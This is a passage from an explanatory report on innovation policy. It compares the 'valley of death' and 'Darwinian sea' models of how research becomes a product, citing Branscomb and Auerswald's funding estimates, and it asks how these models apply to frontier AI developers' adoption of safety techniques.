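# Valley of death and Darwinian sea: two models of how research becomes a product, and which fits AI safety techniques

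## From the linear model to the valley of death, 1945 to 1998

The valley of death is a metaphor from science and technology policy for a shortage of funding midway between research and product. Public grants have paid for the discovery and private investors will pay for a finished product, but few people will pay for the work in between. The Darwinian sea is a rival metaphor for the same middle stage. Lewis Branscomb and Philip Auerswald proposed it in *Between Invention and Innovation* (2002) to describe a contest among many ideas and actors, in which money is one of several scarce resources.

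Both metaphors concern why techniques that work in research so often go unused, and whether the cause is a lack of money or something else. Economists and officials have mostly asked this about industrial products such as solar cells, drugs and pollution controls, but the question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) too. Researchers at universities, non-profits and public institutes devise techniques meant to make AI systems safer. The few companies that train the most capable general models, known as frontier developers, decide whether to use those techniques. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

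### Invention, innovation and the stages between

Branscomb and Auerswald define an invention as a commercially promising idea for a product or service that is based on new science or technology and that its owner can somehow protect. They define an innovation as the successful entry of such a product or service into a market. Branscomb had also defined innovation more widely, as any successful use of a technical idea new to the institution behind it. The wider definition suits safety techniques better, since companies build them into their own systems and seldom sell them. In this report, therefore, an invention is a technical idea that works in principle and looks useful, and it becomes an innovation when someone successfully brings it into use or onto a market.

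Branscomb and Auerswald divide the development of a new product, such as a non-stick frying pan, into five stages. In the first, basic research, chemists study why fats cling to some surfaces and slide off others. In the second, one of them coats a steel disc and shows that a fried egg slides off it. This proof of concept is the invention. In the third, early-stage technology development, somebody has to find out whether the coating survives a thousand washes, whether a factory can spread it evenly on a curved pan, what each pan will cost and which cooks would pay that much. This stage ends when the answers make a business case that an investor can check. In the fourth, product development, the pan reaches the shops and becomes an innovation. In the fifth, production and marketing, the investors begin to see returns.

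The difficulty is in the third stage, the passage from invention to innovation, which Branscomb and Auerswald estimate takes up to a decade. Demonstrating the egg on the disc answers almost none of an investor's questions, and the chemist has already published the interesting part of the work.

### Vannevar Bush and the linear model

The habit of seeing these stages as a line in American policy goes back to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government's wartime research agency. In November 1944, President Roosevelt wrote to him for advice on science in peacetime. Bush replied in *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945) that basic research is "the pacemaker of technological progress". He wrote that new products do not appear full-grown but rest on new principles that come from scientific research (reproduced in Quality Digest). He also wrote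 in the introduction that a nation that depends on others for its basic knowledge will progress slowly in industry and compete weakly abroad (quoted in Tufts Now, 2025).

The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, found two canons in Bush's view of research. The first was that basic research seeks general laws of nature and conflicts with practical aims. Bush expected applied work to drive out pure work if scientists mixed the two. The second was the pacemaker claim, that basic research drives technological progress. Together they imply a policy of shielding scientists from practical aims and funding their work, in the expectation that technology will follow.

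The linear model turned that policy into a theory, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, then to products. Branscomb and Auerswald summarise it with some impatience. Scientists get great ideas from their research and hand them to somebody who works out how to turn them into a technology, and the result "somehow gets to an engineer" in the private sector. The valley of death model later put a gap at this unexplained step. By their account, American policy rested for decades on the assumption that leadership in basic science and military research would automatically bring broad economic benefit. Political support for basic research built up the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the major research universities, while the government largely left the later stages to firms.

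### Arrow on why firms underinvest

Bush had asserted that the state should pay for basic research. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason why markets would not pay for enough of it. His *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treated invention as the production of knowledge and identified three problems with knowledge as a good that people buy and sell.

An inventor can keep only part of the benefit of an invention. Suppose the research behind the pan costs $10 million and the coating is worth $30 million to everyone, including cooks and rival manufacturers. Rivals copy it, so the inventing firm keeps only $6 million. Economists call the $30 million the social value and the $6 million the private value. The share the firm keeps, here a fifth, is its value capture. A firm that considers only its own accounts will turn down this project, even though society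 would have gained $20 million from it.

Knowledge is also indivisible. Finding the recipe costs the same whether it is used on one pan or ten million, and each further use costs nothing. Any price high enough to repay the research therefore excludes some people who could have used the recipe at no cost to anyone, but giving the recipe away would repay none of the research.

Inventors also bear a risk of failure that nobody will insure, because failure depends partly on their own decisions and an insurer cannot tell bad luck from bad work. Selling shares in the project spreads the risk, but Arrow pointed out that the managers then have less reason to make good decisions, because they no longer receive the full reward.

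In his summing-up, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Arrow added that the underinvestment will be greater for more basic research. If so, private funding should rise steadily from the laboratory to the shop, with no valley in between. Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak (2007) later argued formally, in *A Valley of Death in the Innovation Sequence*, that Arrow's reasons explain why research in general is underfunded but do not by themselves explain a funding gap in the middle.

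Even when capital is plentiful, the pan can fail to reach the market because knowledge is hard to trade. Branscomb and Auerswald draw here on the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who complained in 1996 that his colleagues had dwelt too little on this difficulty and too much on knowledge as a public good, which many people can use at once and nobody can easily keep from others. To prove what the recipe is worth, the chemist may have to reveal it. A manufacturer who suspects that she knows more than she has disclosed will bid low. When the deal fails, it looks to the chemist like a lack of funding.

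### Kline and Rosenberg's objection

Stephen Kline, an engineer, and Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, criticized the linear model in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986). They argued that most innovations begin with a design for a market that somebody thinks exists, and that designers first use existing knowledge. Designers turn to research when that knowledge isn't enough, which can happen during design, during testing or after the first sales. Kline and Rosenberg called this the chain-linked model. Its central chain runs from a potential market to a first design, then to detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and finally distribution. Feedback paths lead from each step to the ones before it.

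Buyers of the pan might scratch the coating with metal spoons and complain. The maker might then try a tougher primer, find that no known primer holds, and pay chemists to study why polymers adhere to steel. Sales would then have led to basic research, the reverse of the order in the linear model.

Kline and Rosenberg drew on engineering practice and the history of technology to give a better description of innovation, but they did not test it statistically. Later interviews support their description. For Branscomb and Auerswald's study, consultants from Booz Allen Hamilton interviewed managers at 31 large and mid-size companies and eight venture capital firms. Most accepted the usual stages as labels, but many objected to their neat order and described parallel streams of work, loops back through the stages and links to developments outside the company. Events in the 1980s had already weakened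 the old assumption. Japanese firms overtook American ones in several high-technology industries, and well-known American companies failed to bring inventions from their own laboratories to market.

The congressional Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *Innovation and Commercialization of Emerging Technology* (1995) that radical innovations often need entirely new institutions and relationships around them. It said policymakers should consider these as well as how firms develop particular products.

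This is a problem for the valley image, which assumes that projects move in a line. If projects loop back to earlier stages, one team may pass through the middle several times and lack something different each time, such as a testing site, then a manager, then money. The image still partly fits, because budgets are divided by stage. Governments classify research spending as basic, applied or development, and each agency or investor funds its own part of the process, so a project can fall between two budgets whatever route the idea took.

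### The phrase before the House report

The phrase "valley of death" was in official use before the congressman usually associated with it adopted it. The U.S. Small Business Administration used it in the title of *Bridging the Valley of Death* (1994), a study for the Environmental Protection Agency on small firms that develop or buy environmental technology. The study team held roundtables in three cities, visited firms and canvassed twenty lenders.

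They described six stages of development. A firm's need for capital almost always rises through these stages, and the supply does not keep up. A founder begins with unpaid work, savings, money from relatives and perhaps a research grant, which usually run out before a final model exists. Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, typically wait until a demonstration has proved the technology, but the demonstration is the expensive part. Only five per cent of American venture capital firms were actively investing in the environmental industry. Plotted against the stages, the supply of capital forms an upside-down bell curve.

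The same study also listed obstacles of a different kind. Regulators granted permits site by site, which split the market into 200 to 300 districts, each with its own tests. Few places offered full-scale testing. Customers worried that an untried device would put them in breach of the rules, so they stayed with what regulators already knew. In a trade journal's survey, venture capitalists' top reason for turning down environmental deals was a lack of seasoned managers. The study recommended a new investment bank for the industry but warned that none of its remedies would work while the regulatory problems persisted. In 1994, the phrase "valley of death" thus came with an explanation that treated the shortage of money as partly a symptom of other problems. The evidence was testimony from people with a stake in the remedies, since developers want capital and investors want fewer permits.

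*Surviving the Valley of Death* (1996), an article by Frank and colleagues in the *Journal of Technology Transfer*, brought the phrase into the scholarly literature. Later writers list it among the works that blame the valley on a shortage of money for applied research. In March 1998 the magazine of the US Department of Agriculture's Agricultural Research Service (ARS) carried an article about a consortium that linked companies with publicly funded science. The article said that, thanks to early investment by industry, Death Valley was "growing narrower and shallower and easier to bridge". Six months later a committee of Congress described the same gap as growing wider and deeper, and neither text based its claim on a measurement.

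### What the House report said and what the drawing shows

In February 1997 the Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, and the chairman of the House Committee on Science asked for an update of Bush's report, which was by then more than fifty years old. Vern Ehlers, a Republican congressman from Michigan who had been a physics professor, released the update with his colleagues on 24 September 1998 as *Unlocking Our Future*. *Ehlers Releases National Science Policy Study* reported that it took 20 months and was 74 pages long. Physics World's *US looks to unlock the future in science* (1998) reported that Ehlers and his colleagues thought American science policy needed "fine tuning rather than a major overhaul".

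The valley appears in the third chapter, *The Private Sector's Role in the Scientific Enterprise*, which discusses what Charles Vest, then president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called mid-level research, the work that turns basic results into an emerging technology and then into a product. The committee thought that companies should do this work but saw them retreating from it, because global competition and impatient shareholders pushed them toward projects that would pay off soon. The federal government, short of money, was concentrating on basic research. The committee wrote that the gap between the two had always existed and was widening as both drew back.

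The committee wrote that there was a large reservoir of private funds for promising young technology firms. To get that money invested, it proposed tax policies that favour capital formation, a permanent tax credit for research and lighter regulation. It also wanted stronger partnerships between universities, states and industry, better databases of federal research and secure intellectual property. It opposed direct federal funding to close the gap, arguing that this would take money from basic research, that nobody else would replace that money, and that the gap was too large for the government to handle alone. It said that other countries' attempts to help particular technologies to market had usually failed, and concluded that "the market is the best selector of new technologies".

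The chapter also quotes testimony from Branscomb, who put little weight on money. He told the committee that the most powerful means of spreading knowledge was the movement of young scientists, engineers and doctors from universities into companies. Four years later, he offered the Darwinian sea as a replacement for the valley.

Branscomb and Auerswald reprint a later drawing of the valley of death, which they credit to Ehlers in 2000. Its labels put basic research and invention on one side of the valley, and applied research and innovation on the other. Another label describes the drawing as a political picture of the "gap". It has no labels for tax rules, permits, partnerships or graduates changing jobs. Branscomb and Auerswald objected that the name suggests barren ground, whereas they saw a crowded place. The drawing also gives the gap a fixed position. The committee had described the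 gap as the result of two retreats, and the Small Business Administration had put it later, around the demonstration of a working model. People who say "valley of death" can therefore mean different stages between research and product.

### Bridge funding and the Advanced Technology Program

The image of a valley suggests a bridge, which in policy terms means public funding that supports a project from proof of concept until private investors take over, although the report that made the phrase "valley of death" famous in Congress rejected this remedy.

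The standard American example, the Advanced Technology Program, is older than the drawing. Congress set it up in 1988 within the Department of Commerce to share with companies the cost of developing technologies too risky for them to fund alone. According to Hand, in *ATP and the Valley of Death*, critics charged from early on that it paid for duplicative research and that some awards were corporate welfare for the largest recipients. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed the programme and found it mostly successful but in need of improvement. The programme also paid for Branscomb and Auerswald's 2002 study, which is a reason to read their case for federal funding with some care.

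The main dispute is whether public money adds to what firms would have spent or replaces it. A more direct way to choose between the two metaphors is to compare projects that receive a bridge grant with similar projects that do not. If projects stall for lack of money, the funded ones should reach the market more often. If they stall because they lack a permit, a manager or a buyer who can judge the technology, the grant will only keep them going a little longer before they stall.

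By 2004 the phrase "valley of death" had spread well beyond start-up companies. The National Research Council's *Accelerating Technology Transition* (2004), a report on military materials, called it "an icon" for the difficulty of commercialising or implementing proven technologies. The word "implementing" extends the idea to techniques that nobody intends to sell, which include most AI safety techniques.

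### How developers build a language model, and where a safety technique can enter

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training consists of adjusting them.

In pretraining, the developer collects an enormous amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions. A large pretraining run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a developer cannot cheaply repeat one to test an outsider's idea.

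Fine-tuning is further training on smaller, more carefully chosen material: example answers written by people, judgements about which of two answers is better, or tasks with results that a computer can check. It teaches the model to behave as an assistant and to refuse certain requests. The developer's staff and invited outsiders then test the model. After release, people use it through a chat page or a programming interface. The developer usually adds monitors, which are separate programs, often smaller models, that check requests and answers and block some or flag them for review.

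Developers can introduce a safety technique at any of these points. They can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, change what fine-tuning rewards, add a test before release, attach a monitor afterwards, or mark the model's output so that others can recognise it as machine-made. Engineers can add a monitor to a finished model and remove it if it causes trouble, whereas a company that tries a technique that alters pretraining risks a whole training run.

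Branscomb and Auerswald's third stage looks different for AI safety techniques than for the frying pan. A paper typically shows that a technique works on a small model under laboratory conditions. Someone must then find out whether it still works on a far larger model, how much it slows the answers, how much computing it uses, and whether it makes the model worse at the things customers pay for. Outsiders can do part of this work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, only its staff or people it admits can finish the work, and a university grant does not by itself provide that access.

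### A scale of adoption

Adoption here means that a developer has used a technique to train, test or run a released model, according to the developer's own statement. Four steps are enough to distinguish the degrees of adoption.

| Step | What the developer does | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| In a released model | Trains or runs a model with the technique, and people outside the company can use that model | A statement that ties the technique to a model or product |
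| In testing only | Applies the technique to examine a model, but the released system works without it | A published account of the tests, such as the system card that accompanies many new models |
| Under study, no stated use | Publishes research on the technique, alone or with outsiders | A paper or post with no claim that any model depends on it |
| No known use | Nothing that the public can see | None |

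Only the first two of the four steps count as adoption. The second and third are the easiest to confuse, because a company's research paper about a technique can read like an announcement that the company relies on it, when the paper often only describes an experiment by a few employees.

Developers do not disclose every technique they use, because a detailed description of a monitor helps people evade it and because training methods are trade secrets. The bottom step of the scale is therefore "no known use" rather than "unused", and a technique's place on the scale is a minimum as of a given date. Leaving a technique out is some evidence of non-use when a company publishes a long, specific account of its safeguards, but hardly any evidence when it publishes almost nothing. Reports of use can also make outside research seem more widely adopted than it is. A developer may truthfully report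 using a technique that it applies to only a small share of its traffic. Its staff may also have arrived at something similar without reading the outside paper, in which case the technique is in use but the external research did not cross the valley of death.

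## The Darwinian sea and the first measurement of the gap, 2000 to 2005

When the House committee warned in 1998 that the gap between research and industry was widening, no official statistics recorded how much the United States spent on work in that gap. In a study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the Advanced Technology Program, Branscomb and Auerswald tried to estimate this spending. They asked who pays for early-stage technology development and why firms find it so hard to raise money for it.

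They did not test whether a funding gap exists, and thought that doing so would be extremely difficult. Economists define such a gap as the amount by which spending falls short of what would be best for society. Measuring it would have required knowing how much money early-stage projects were seeking, how much was available, and what each extra project would have been worth to society. Earlier studies had estimated that society gains much more from research than the firms that pay for it do, but those studies combined all the stages and so could not show whether the shortfall was worst in the middle.

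### Workshops, interviews and two estimates

Branscomb and Auerswald held two workshops for practitioners in early 2001, one in Washington and one at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and a third at Harvard that May to discuss their first results. The guests included venture capitalists, entrepreneurs, corporate technology managers, university licensing officers and angel investors (wealthy people who put their own money into young companies). Harvard researchers wrote four case studies of projects that participants had managed. The consultants from Booz Allen Hamilton did their interviews between July 2001 and January 2002.

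The 2002 study lists 46 interviews in its abstract but 39 in its summary. The lower number is almost certainly right, because NIST's 2005 companion volume, *Understanding Private-Sector Decision Making for Early-Stage Technology Development*, also has 39. The interviewees included 31 companies, which accounted for about 7 per cent of American corporate research spending. The consultants mostly approached firms they already knew and did not try to draw a representative sample. The workshops had a similar slant, since the guests included past winners of Advanced Technology Program awards and people nominated by leading investors. Few of the guests are likely to have been inventors who had given up, which weakens the evidence about why projects die.

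The authors based their spending estimate on figures from 1998, the latest year with complete data and a calmer one than those that followed. Venture capital firms invested $17 billion in 1998, more than $100 billion in 2000 at the height of the internet boom, and $37 billion in 2001. Because no survey had a category for the early stage, they made a restrictive estimate, which counted only money clearly meant for this stage, and an inclusive one, which counted whatever might reasonably belong to it.

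### Who paid for the early stage

All sources put a total of $266 billion into research, development and new ventures in 1998. The early stage received $5.4 billion of this (2 per cent) by the restrictive estimate and $37.5 billion (14 per cent) by the inclusive one. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and those for the states date from 1995.

| Source of money | All support for innovation | Early stage, restrictive | Early stage, inclusive |
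|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 149.7 | 1.7 | 16.8 |
| Federal government | 72.1 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| Angel investors | 20.0 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| Venture capital | 16.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Universities | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| State governments | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 265.9 | 5.4 | 37.5 |

Companies, angel investors and the federal government provided 85 to 91 per cent of the early-stage money. Venture capital, which the press of the time credited with most new technology, provided 2 to 7 per cent.

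The sevenfold range between the totals reflects how much guesswork went into them. The restrictive company figure covers only the 200 or so firms that spent most on research. It rests on the assumption that these firms did 9.4 per cent of their research in central laboratories, the average for a sample of six companies, and on a guess by Branscomb, who had been IBM's chief scientist, that about 15 per cent of the work in such laboratories was early-stage. The inclusive figure counts half of what companies spent on basic research and a third of what they spent on applied research. Branscomb and Auerswald called the first fraction arbitrary and said the second was probably too high.

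The Booz Allen interviews led to a separate estimate of $13.2 billion for companies in 2000, nearer the top of the range. Branscomb and Auerswald describe this as 9 per cent of corporate research spending, which is roughly its share in the eight industries the consultants covered. NIST describes it as 7.3 per cent, which is the share that $13.2 billion makes up of research spending in all industries. NIST thought the true amount was probably lower, because the firms in the sample spent more on research, relative to their sales, than their industries did.

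The federal share is less certain than the study's summary suggests. The summary puts it at roughly 30 per cent, but the study's chart shows 25.1 per cent on the restrictive estimate and 20.5 per cent on the inclusive one. The study treats the similarity of the shares under both estimates as somewhat reassuring, but warns that the truth might combine a low figure for one source with a high figure for another. If the low figure is right for federal funding and the high figures are right for every other source, the federal share falls to about 4 per cent. In the reverse case, it rises to about 65 per cent. Venture capital's share stays at or below 14 per cent under any such combination. The data therefore support the finding that venture capital played a small part, but they leave the federal share very uncertain.

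### Money that waits and money that vouches

By February 2002, venture capitalists had $75 billion in commitments that they had not yet invested, more than the whole industry had invested from 1990 to 1998, and several leading firms were returning money to investors. Yet entrepreneurs kept reporting that they could not raise between $200,000 and $2 million. The median venture deal was about $7 million. A fund that manages hundreds of millions of dollars cannot supervise hundreds of small projects, and it has a duty to earn a return, so it prefers companies that have already finished the early stage.

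Even the money labelled "early-stage" often had little to do with technology. In 1999, investors put $25 million or more at a time into new internet companies that spent much of it on advertising. Webvan, an online grocer, had spent about $1 billion by early 2001, including $54 million on developing its computer systems.

Angel investors are among the largest sources in the table, but Hans Severiens, founder of a Silicon Valley investors' club called the Band of Angels, told the Palo Alto workshop that his members thought much like venture capitalists. He said of the gap between invention and innovation that "we don't really play there very much". The inclusive estimate for angels multiplies 20,000 technology start-ups by an average of $500,000 each, and the authors called the result generous. Severiens's remark is a reason to favor the lower end of their range.

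Branscomb and Auerswald also concluded that federal money adds to private money and does not replace it. This claim depends on testimony, because an estimate of how much each source spent cannot establish it. Bruce Griffing of General Electric said that he and his boss went to Jack Welch, the chief executive, to save a project on a new material for medical imaging, which the head of the medical business opposed. Griffing doubted that they would have won without their federal research contracts, which showed Welch that outsiders thought the work worth paying for. Hylan Lyon of Marlow Industries said that a series of small federal awards had convinced his senior managers that his plans were credible.

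Both men valued the awards partly as an expert opinion that their managers could not easily form. If the awards worked this way, a lack of reliable judgement was holding the projects back, along with any lack of cash. But both projects survived, and accounts from surviving projects cannot show what would have happened without the awards. Economists later tested the effect of grants by comparing firms that narrowly won them with firms that narrowly missed out.

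### Why software firms seemed to spend nothing

In the Booz Allen interviews, the share of research money going to the early stage was 33 per cent in chemicals, 13 per cent in biopharmaceuticals, 11 per cent in electronics and 3 per cent in cars. It was essentially zero in computer software, although the software industry spent a larger part of its sales on research and development than any other industry in the survey.

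NIST's definition explains most of this. It counted work as early-stage only if it aimed at something disruptive, meaning an unfamiliar market or a product that clashed with the firm's existing products or ways of working. Software managers told the consultants that they built new programs with established languages and tools, so the consultants classed the programs as product development. They did the same with prototypes of entirely new products, which took about 9 per cent of the firms' research budgets, reasoning that customers' wishes, not new technology, had prompted them. Managers also said they had little time for invention, because part of the team that wrote a product had to support its users once it was on sale, and customers expected a new version every two or three years.

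The sample also contained only six software firms, which together did 1.5 per cent of the industry's research. Microsoft, Oracle and Sun were not among them. NIST acknowledged that the figure for the industry might therefore be too low.

This classification matters for any technique made of code. To develop the non-stick pan, a firm has to build a trial production line, and the cost appears separately in its accounts. A new program usually runs on the same kind of machine as the finished product, and the same engineers may turn one into the other, so the cost of finding out whether it works for a million users is counted as ordinary development. A zero in the early-stage column could therefore mean that turning a prototype into a product is cheap, or that it is expensive but nobody records the cost separately.

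AI safety techniques are mostly code, so their development is probably hard to see in spending data for the same reason. Unlike the builders of the software in the survey, people building safety techniques cannot assume the underlying technology is mature. A training method that works on a small model may not work on a large one, which is the kind of technical uncertainty NIST meant to count. The survey gives no good reason to expect safety techniques to become products easily just because they need no factory.

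### The five-stage diagram and its critics

Branscomb and Auerswald divided the path from basic research to production and marketing into five stages and listed the usual funders of each. The estimates above cover the third, the early stage. Public research agencies and corporate research laboratories pay for work up to the proof of concept. Angel investors, companies, technology laboratories and the larger federal grants to small businesses pay for the early stage. Venture capital pays for product development, and ordinary shares and bank loans follow once the product sells.

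The early stage begins with the proof of concept, or proof of principle. It ends with what engineers call reduction to practice, when a working model has settled specifications and is made by a process close to the one a factory would use. At that point the inventor can promise an investor a cost and a delivery date and expect to meet them.

People who managed such projects objected to the straight row of boxes, and some of the Booz Allen interviewees said the real process was more like a web. Mark Myers, formerly of Xerox, pointed out that companies take out patents throughout the process, whereas the diagram placed the patent at the start. Colin Blaydon of Dartmouth College said it omitted the many points at which a project can branch off or end in something other than a product. The head of technology at a machinery manufacturer told the interviewers that companies sometimes discover late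 that a technology they had thought proven is not ready. The project then has to go back a stage, though its budget may no longer cover that stage.

The authors accepted much of this criticism and added arrows between the boxes. The criticism also weakens the spending estimates, which assume that each dollar belongs to one stage. If a team returns to the laboratory halfway through product development, the accounts may never record the early-stage work.

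### Why researchers stop at the proof of principle

After setting out these stages, Branscomb and Auerswald introduced the Darwinian sea. They put research on one shore, business and finance on the other, and between them a sea full of competing ideas, where survival goes to "the creative, the agile, the persistent". They then described three challenges that a project faces in the crossing.

The first is motivation. Few academic scientists have a reason to do the years of costly work that follow a proof of principle, and neither do the agencies that fund them.

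Companies ran into this problem too. In the Booz Allen interviews, a telecommunications executive said his firm would have preferred less risky joint projects with universities, but most professors were interested only in cutting-edge work. The firm could not buy the research it wanted, even with money and a university partner. Some states tried to change the incentive. Kentucky, for instance, set up a $20 million fund that could pay university researchers up to $75,000 a year for three years to develop a technology further. Such a grant helps only if the researcher wants to do the work or can hire someone who does.

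### Technologists and managers who cannot judge each other

The second challenge is a lack of trust between the technologist and the manager or investor who controls the money. The technologist knows what is feasible and what is new, and risks their reputation on that judgment. The manager or investor knows how products reach buyers, and is usually risking other people's money. Neither can easily check the other's claims. Branscomb and Auerswald argued that the sea grows deeper as trust between the two falls.

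At the Palo Alto workshop, Gerald Adolph of Booz Allen Hamilton defined the valley of death in a way that fits this situation better than it fits a shortage of cash. He said a project enters the valley when its costs have grown large enough for management to ask what it will get for the money, but the work is at too early a stage for the team to answer. A team crosses the valley if it has an answer by the time management asks. By this definition, a project can die inside a rich company, and a larger budget may just make management ask sooner.

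Arden Bement, who later became director of NIST, warned at the Washington workshop against overstating the difference between the two characters. In some firms, managers take part from the beginning. An earlier study by Branscomb and Kenneth Morse had suggested that medium-sized firms were especially likely to combine the technical and financial sides this way.

NIST later examined how large firms treat their own inventions and found that much depends on whether an invention fits the firm's existing business. A business unit will normally take up a new technology that serves its existing customers and suits its existing methods. If the firm does not know the market, the invention will reach it only through a partner or a new company, if at all. The hardest cases are inventions that serve the firm's own market but clash with its current products. For this reason, IBM developed its personal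 computer in a special unit, free from the firm's normal business practices.

Another IBM invention had no such protection. John Cocke, an IBM researcher, devised a simplified kind of processor called RISC (reduced instruction set computer). IBM was one of the world's richest technology companies, and its technical executives backed RISC, but its product divisions rejected it because it was incompatible with the company's main computers. Hewlett-Packard released the first machine built around the idea, under a man who had led the IBM research group where it began. IBM did sell RISC processors later.

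### Financing and the information gap

The third challenge is financing. Branscomb and Auerswald agree with proponents of the valley of death model that there are typically few sources of money between research and product, but they list half a dozen, including angel investors, specialised venture firms, military purchasing and university funds. Early-stage projects have many kinds of funder, each with its own conditions, and an inventor may spend months finding out that none of them suits the project.

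Participants at both practitioner workshops agreed that time, people and information were as scarce as cash. John Alic, a consultant on technology policy, thought attention should shift from money to the small groups of technical professionals who support early ventures. Assessing a radical invention requires understanding both the technology and how markets are created in that line of business, and few people have experience in both.

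Angel investors told Jeffrey Sohl, who studied them at the University of New Hampshire, that they had capital and could find any number of laundromats and dry cleaners to invest in, but not enough good technology projects. He concluded that the funding gap had become "more of an information gap". Funders and inventors cannot find each other or judge what the other is offering.

Distance makes the search harder. Sohl estimated that angels make 95 per cent of their investments within half a day's travel, because they want to visit the company and help run it. Inventors near Boston or in Silicon Valley therefore have far more chances than equally good inventors elsewhere to meet someone who can judge their work.

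This evidence calls for some caution because the practitioner workshops took place in early 2001, when investors still had a great deal of money from the boom. Venture investment fell by well over half that year. Branscomb and Auerswald conceded that the timing might have made the information gap look especially important. Investors with too much cash will complain about a lack of good projects, but they may complain of something else after a few years of losses.

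Auerswald and Branscomb's next article, *Valleys of Death and Darwinian Seas* (2003), returned to the information gap. It hypothesized that differences in information and motivation, together with gaps between institutions, may systematically deter private investors from the early stage, and it drew lessons from the Advanced Technology Program. The wording was more cautious than in 2002, when they had stated flatly that markets for this kind of capital are not efficient.

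### Complementary assets and value capture

A project can have a willing researcher, a trusting manager and enough money and still fail because it lacks something that other people own. Economists call these complementary assets. They include suppliers of unusual parts, a sales network, trained users, repair services and specialised equipment. A hydrogen car is of little use without hydrogen stations, and no car maker can build those alone.

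Some participants had faced this problem long before they had a product. Richard Carlson of BP Solar said his company had to build its own manufacturing equipment, which added time and cost. Richard Spitzer of Integrated Magnetoelectronics, which was developing electronic components, had tried borrowing equipment but found that this took a great deal of time and was not good enough for working prototypes. More money would have helped them only if there had been suitable equipment to buy. For outside researchers in AI safety, the nearest equivalent to such equipment is access to a frontier developer's own models.

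The remaining difficulty is value capture, which Adolph explained with the example of a stain-resistant fibre. A fibre maker that sells it for carpets has only the carpet manufacturer between itself and the shops. Carpet manufacturers seldom have strong brands, so the fibre maker can advertise its own name to shoppers and charge for the improvement. If it sells the same fibre for clothing, three to five firms stand between it and the wearer, and each may keep part of the gain.

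Suppose shoppers will pay $8 more for the stain-resistant version, and each firm between them and the fibre maker keeps half of the extra money it receives. The fibre maker gets $4 in carpets, where there is one such firm, and 50 cents in clothing, where there are four. The fibre and its value to the public are the same in both cases, but developing it may be profitable for carpets and not for clothing.

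Adolph added that the maker may also lose the value because competitors offer something similar or because customers can't or won't pay. Unlike in Arrow's account of copying, the fibre maker here loses most of the value even if nobody copies the fibre. General Electric made a similar calculation about the material Griffing worked on, a form of silicon that can be laid down in thin films. It passed over displays for consumer electronics, where margins would be low, and started with aircraft displays, which sold in small numbers, had to perform very well and needed a cheaper factory.

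Money plays a different role in value capture than in the valley image. Investors who turn down the clothing fibre have understood the project correctly, so the information gap does not explain their refusal. A development grant would not change their minds, because the fibre would still earn 50 cents after development. A law, a large buyer or a change in who pays might persuade them.

### How far the sea departs from the valley

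The two metaphors are more alike than their imagery suggests. Branscomb and Auerswald kept the idea that money is scarce between the research laboratory and the business case. In their drawing a project still has to cross from left to right, and the loops and branches that the interviewees described are no clearer than in Ehlers's drawing. Their main change was to add several reasons for failure to the shortage of cash.

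This makes the sea a better description but a weaker theory. Evidence could refute the claim that a shortage of money causes most failures, but the claim that projects fail for many reasons fits almost any result unless it also specifies which reasons matter most and when. Branscomb and Auerswald did not rank the reasons, and could not have done so with their spending data. The word "Darwinian" can also mislead by suggesting that the best ideas win. Branscomb and Auerswald attributed survival to qualities of the people behind the ideas, such as persistence, and their discussion of value capture implies that an idea of great value to the public can fail because its maker cannot profit from it.

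The metaphors also lead to different views of policy. If the gap is a valley, bridging it solves the problem. Branscomb and Auerswald thought the disorder of the sea was probably necessary, because it allows many ways of matching people, money and markets that do not yet exist. They quoted Robert Frosch, a former head of research at General Motors, who held that no organisation can keep its researchers close both to each other and to the market. They still supported federal programmes for the early stage, and expected governments to go on treating these programmes as experiments.

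The two models imply different predictions about grants, though these were not originally stated in this form. Both imply that extra money will save some projects, so a successful grant programme does not show which model is right. Knowing which projects the money saved would be more informative. Under the valley model, a grant should help most projects of reasonable quality by about the same amount. Under the sea model, it should greatly help a few projects, namely those that lacked only money or those for which the award persuaded a sceptical manager, and do little for the rest.

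| Question | Valley of death | Darwinian sea |
|---|---|---|
| Where do projects die? | Between the proof of concept and a business case that investors accept | Anywhere from the first demonstration to the market, sometimes after going back a stage |
| Why do they die? | Public funding has ended and private funding has not begun | Nobody wants to do the development work, managers cannot judge it, equipment or partners are missing, it clashes with existing products, or the maker could keep too little of the benefit |
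| Who survives? | Projects that find a funder for the middle stage | Projects with a persistent champion, good contacts, a close fit with existing products and a way to profit |
| What does extra money do? | Carries most sound projects across | Rescues projects that lack only money or need an outside endorsement, and delays the failure of the others |

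## When economic theory predicts a valley, 2007 to 2014

The valley of death and the Darwinian sea describe how research becomes a product, but neither model derives from investors' choices why funding should dip midway and then recover. Ford and colleagues tried to do this in a study for the US Department of Commerce, which paid for them to examine the valley's causes and possible remedies. President George W. Bush's administration had committed $50 billion over ten years to research and $80 billion to research tax credits.

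They began by observing that Arrow's reasons for underinvestment, such as risk and spillovers (benefits that go to people other than an invention's maker), could not by themselves explain the dip in the middle of the drawing. Because a valley has more funding on both sides, a theory of it also has to explain why money is easier to find for the earliest work.

In 2009 Ford and colleagues published a journal version, with Randy Beard, who had helped to build the model, as first author.

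### The three-stage condition

The model has three stages: basic research, a middle stage that tests whether the idea is technically and economically feasible, and commercial production. An entrepreneur borrows the money for each stage, and a failure at any stage ends the project.

- V is the private value of the finished product, which the entrepreneur receives only if all three stages succeed. It need not come from sales: for an AI safety technique, it would be whatever a developer gains by using it.
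- I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the investments that the three stages require.
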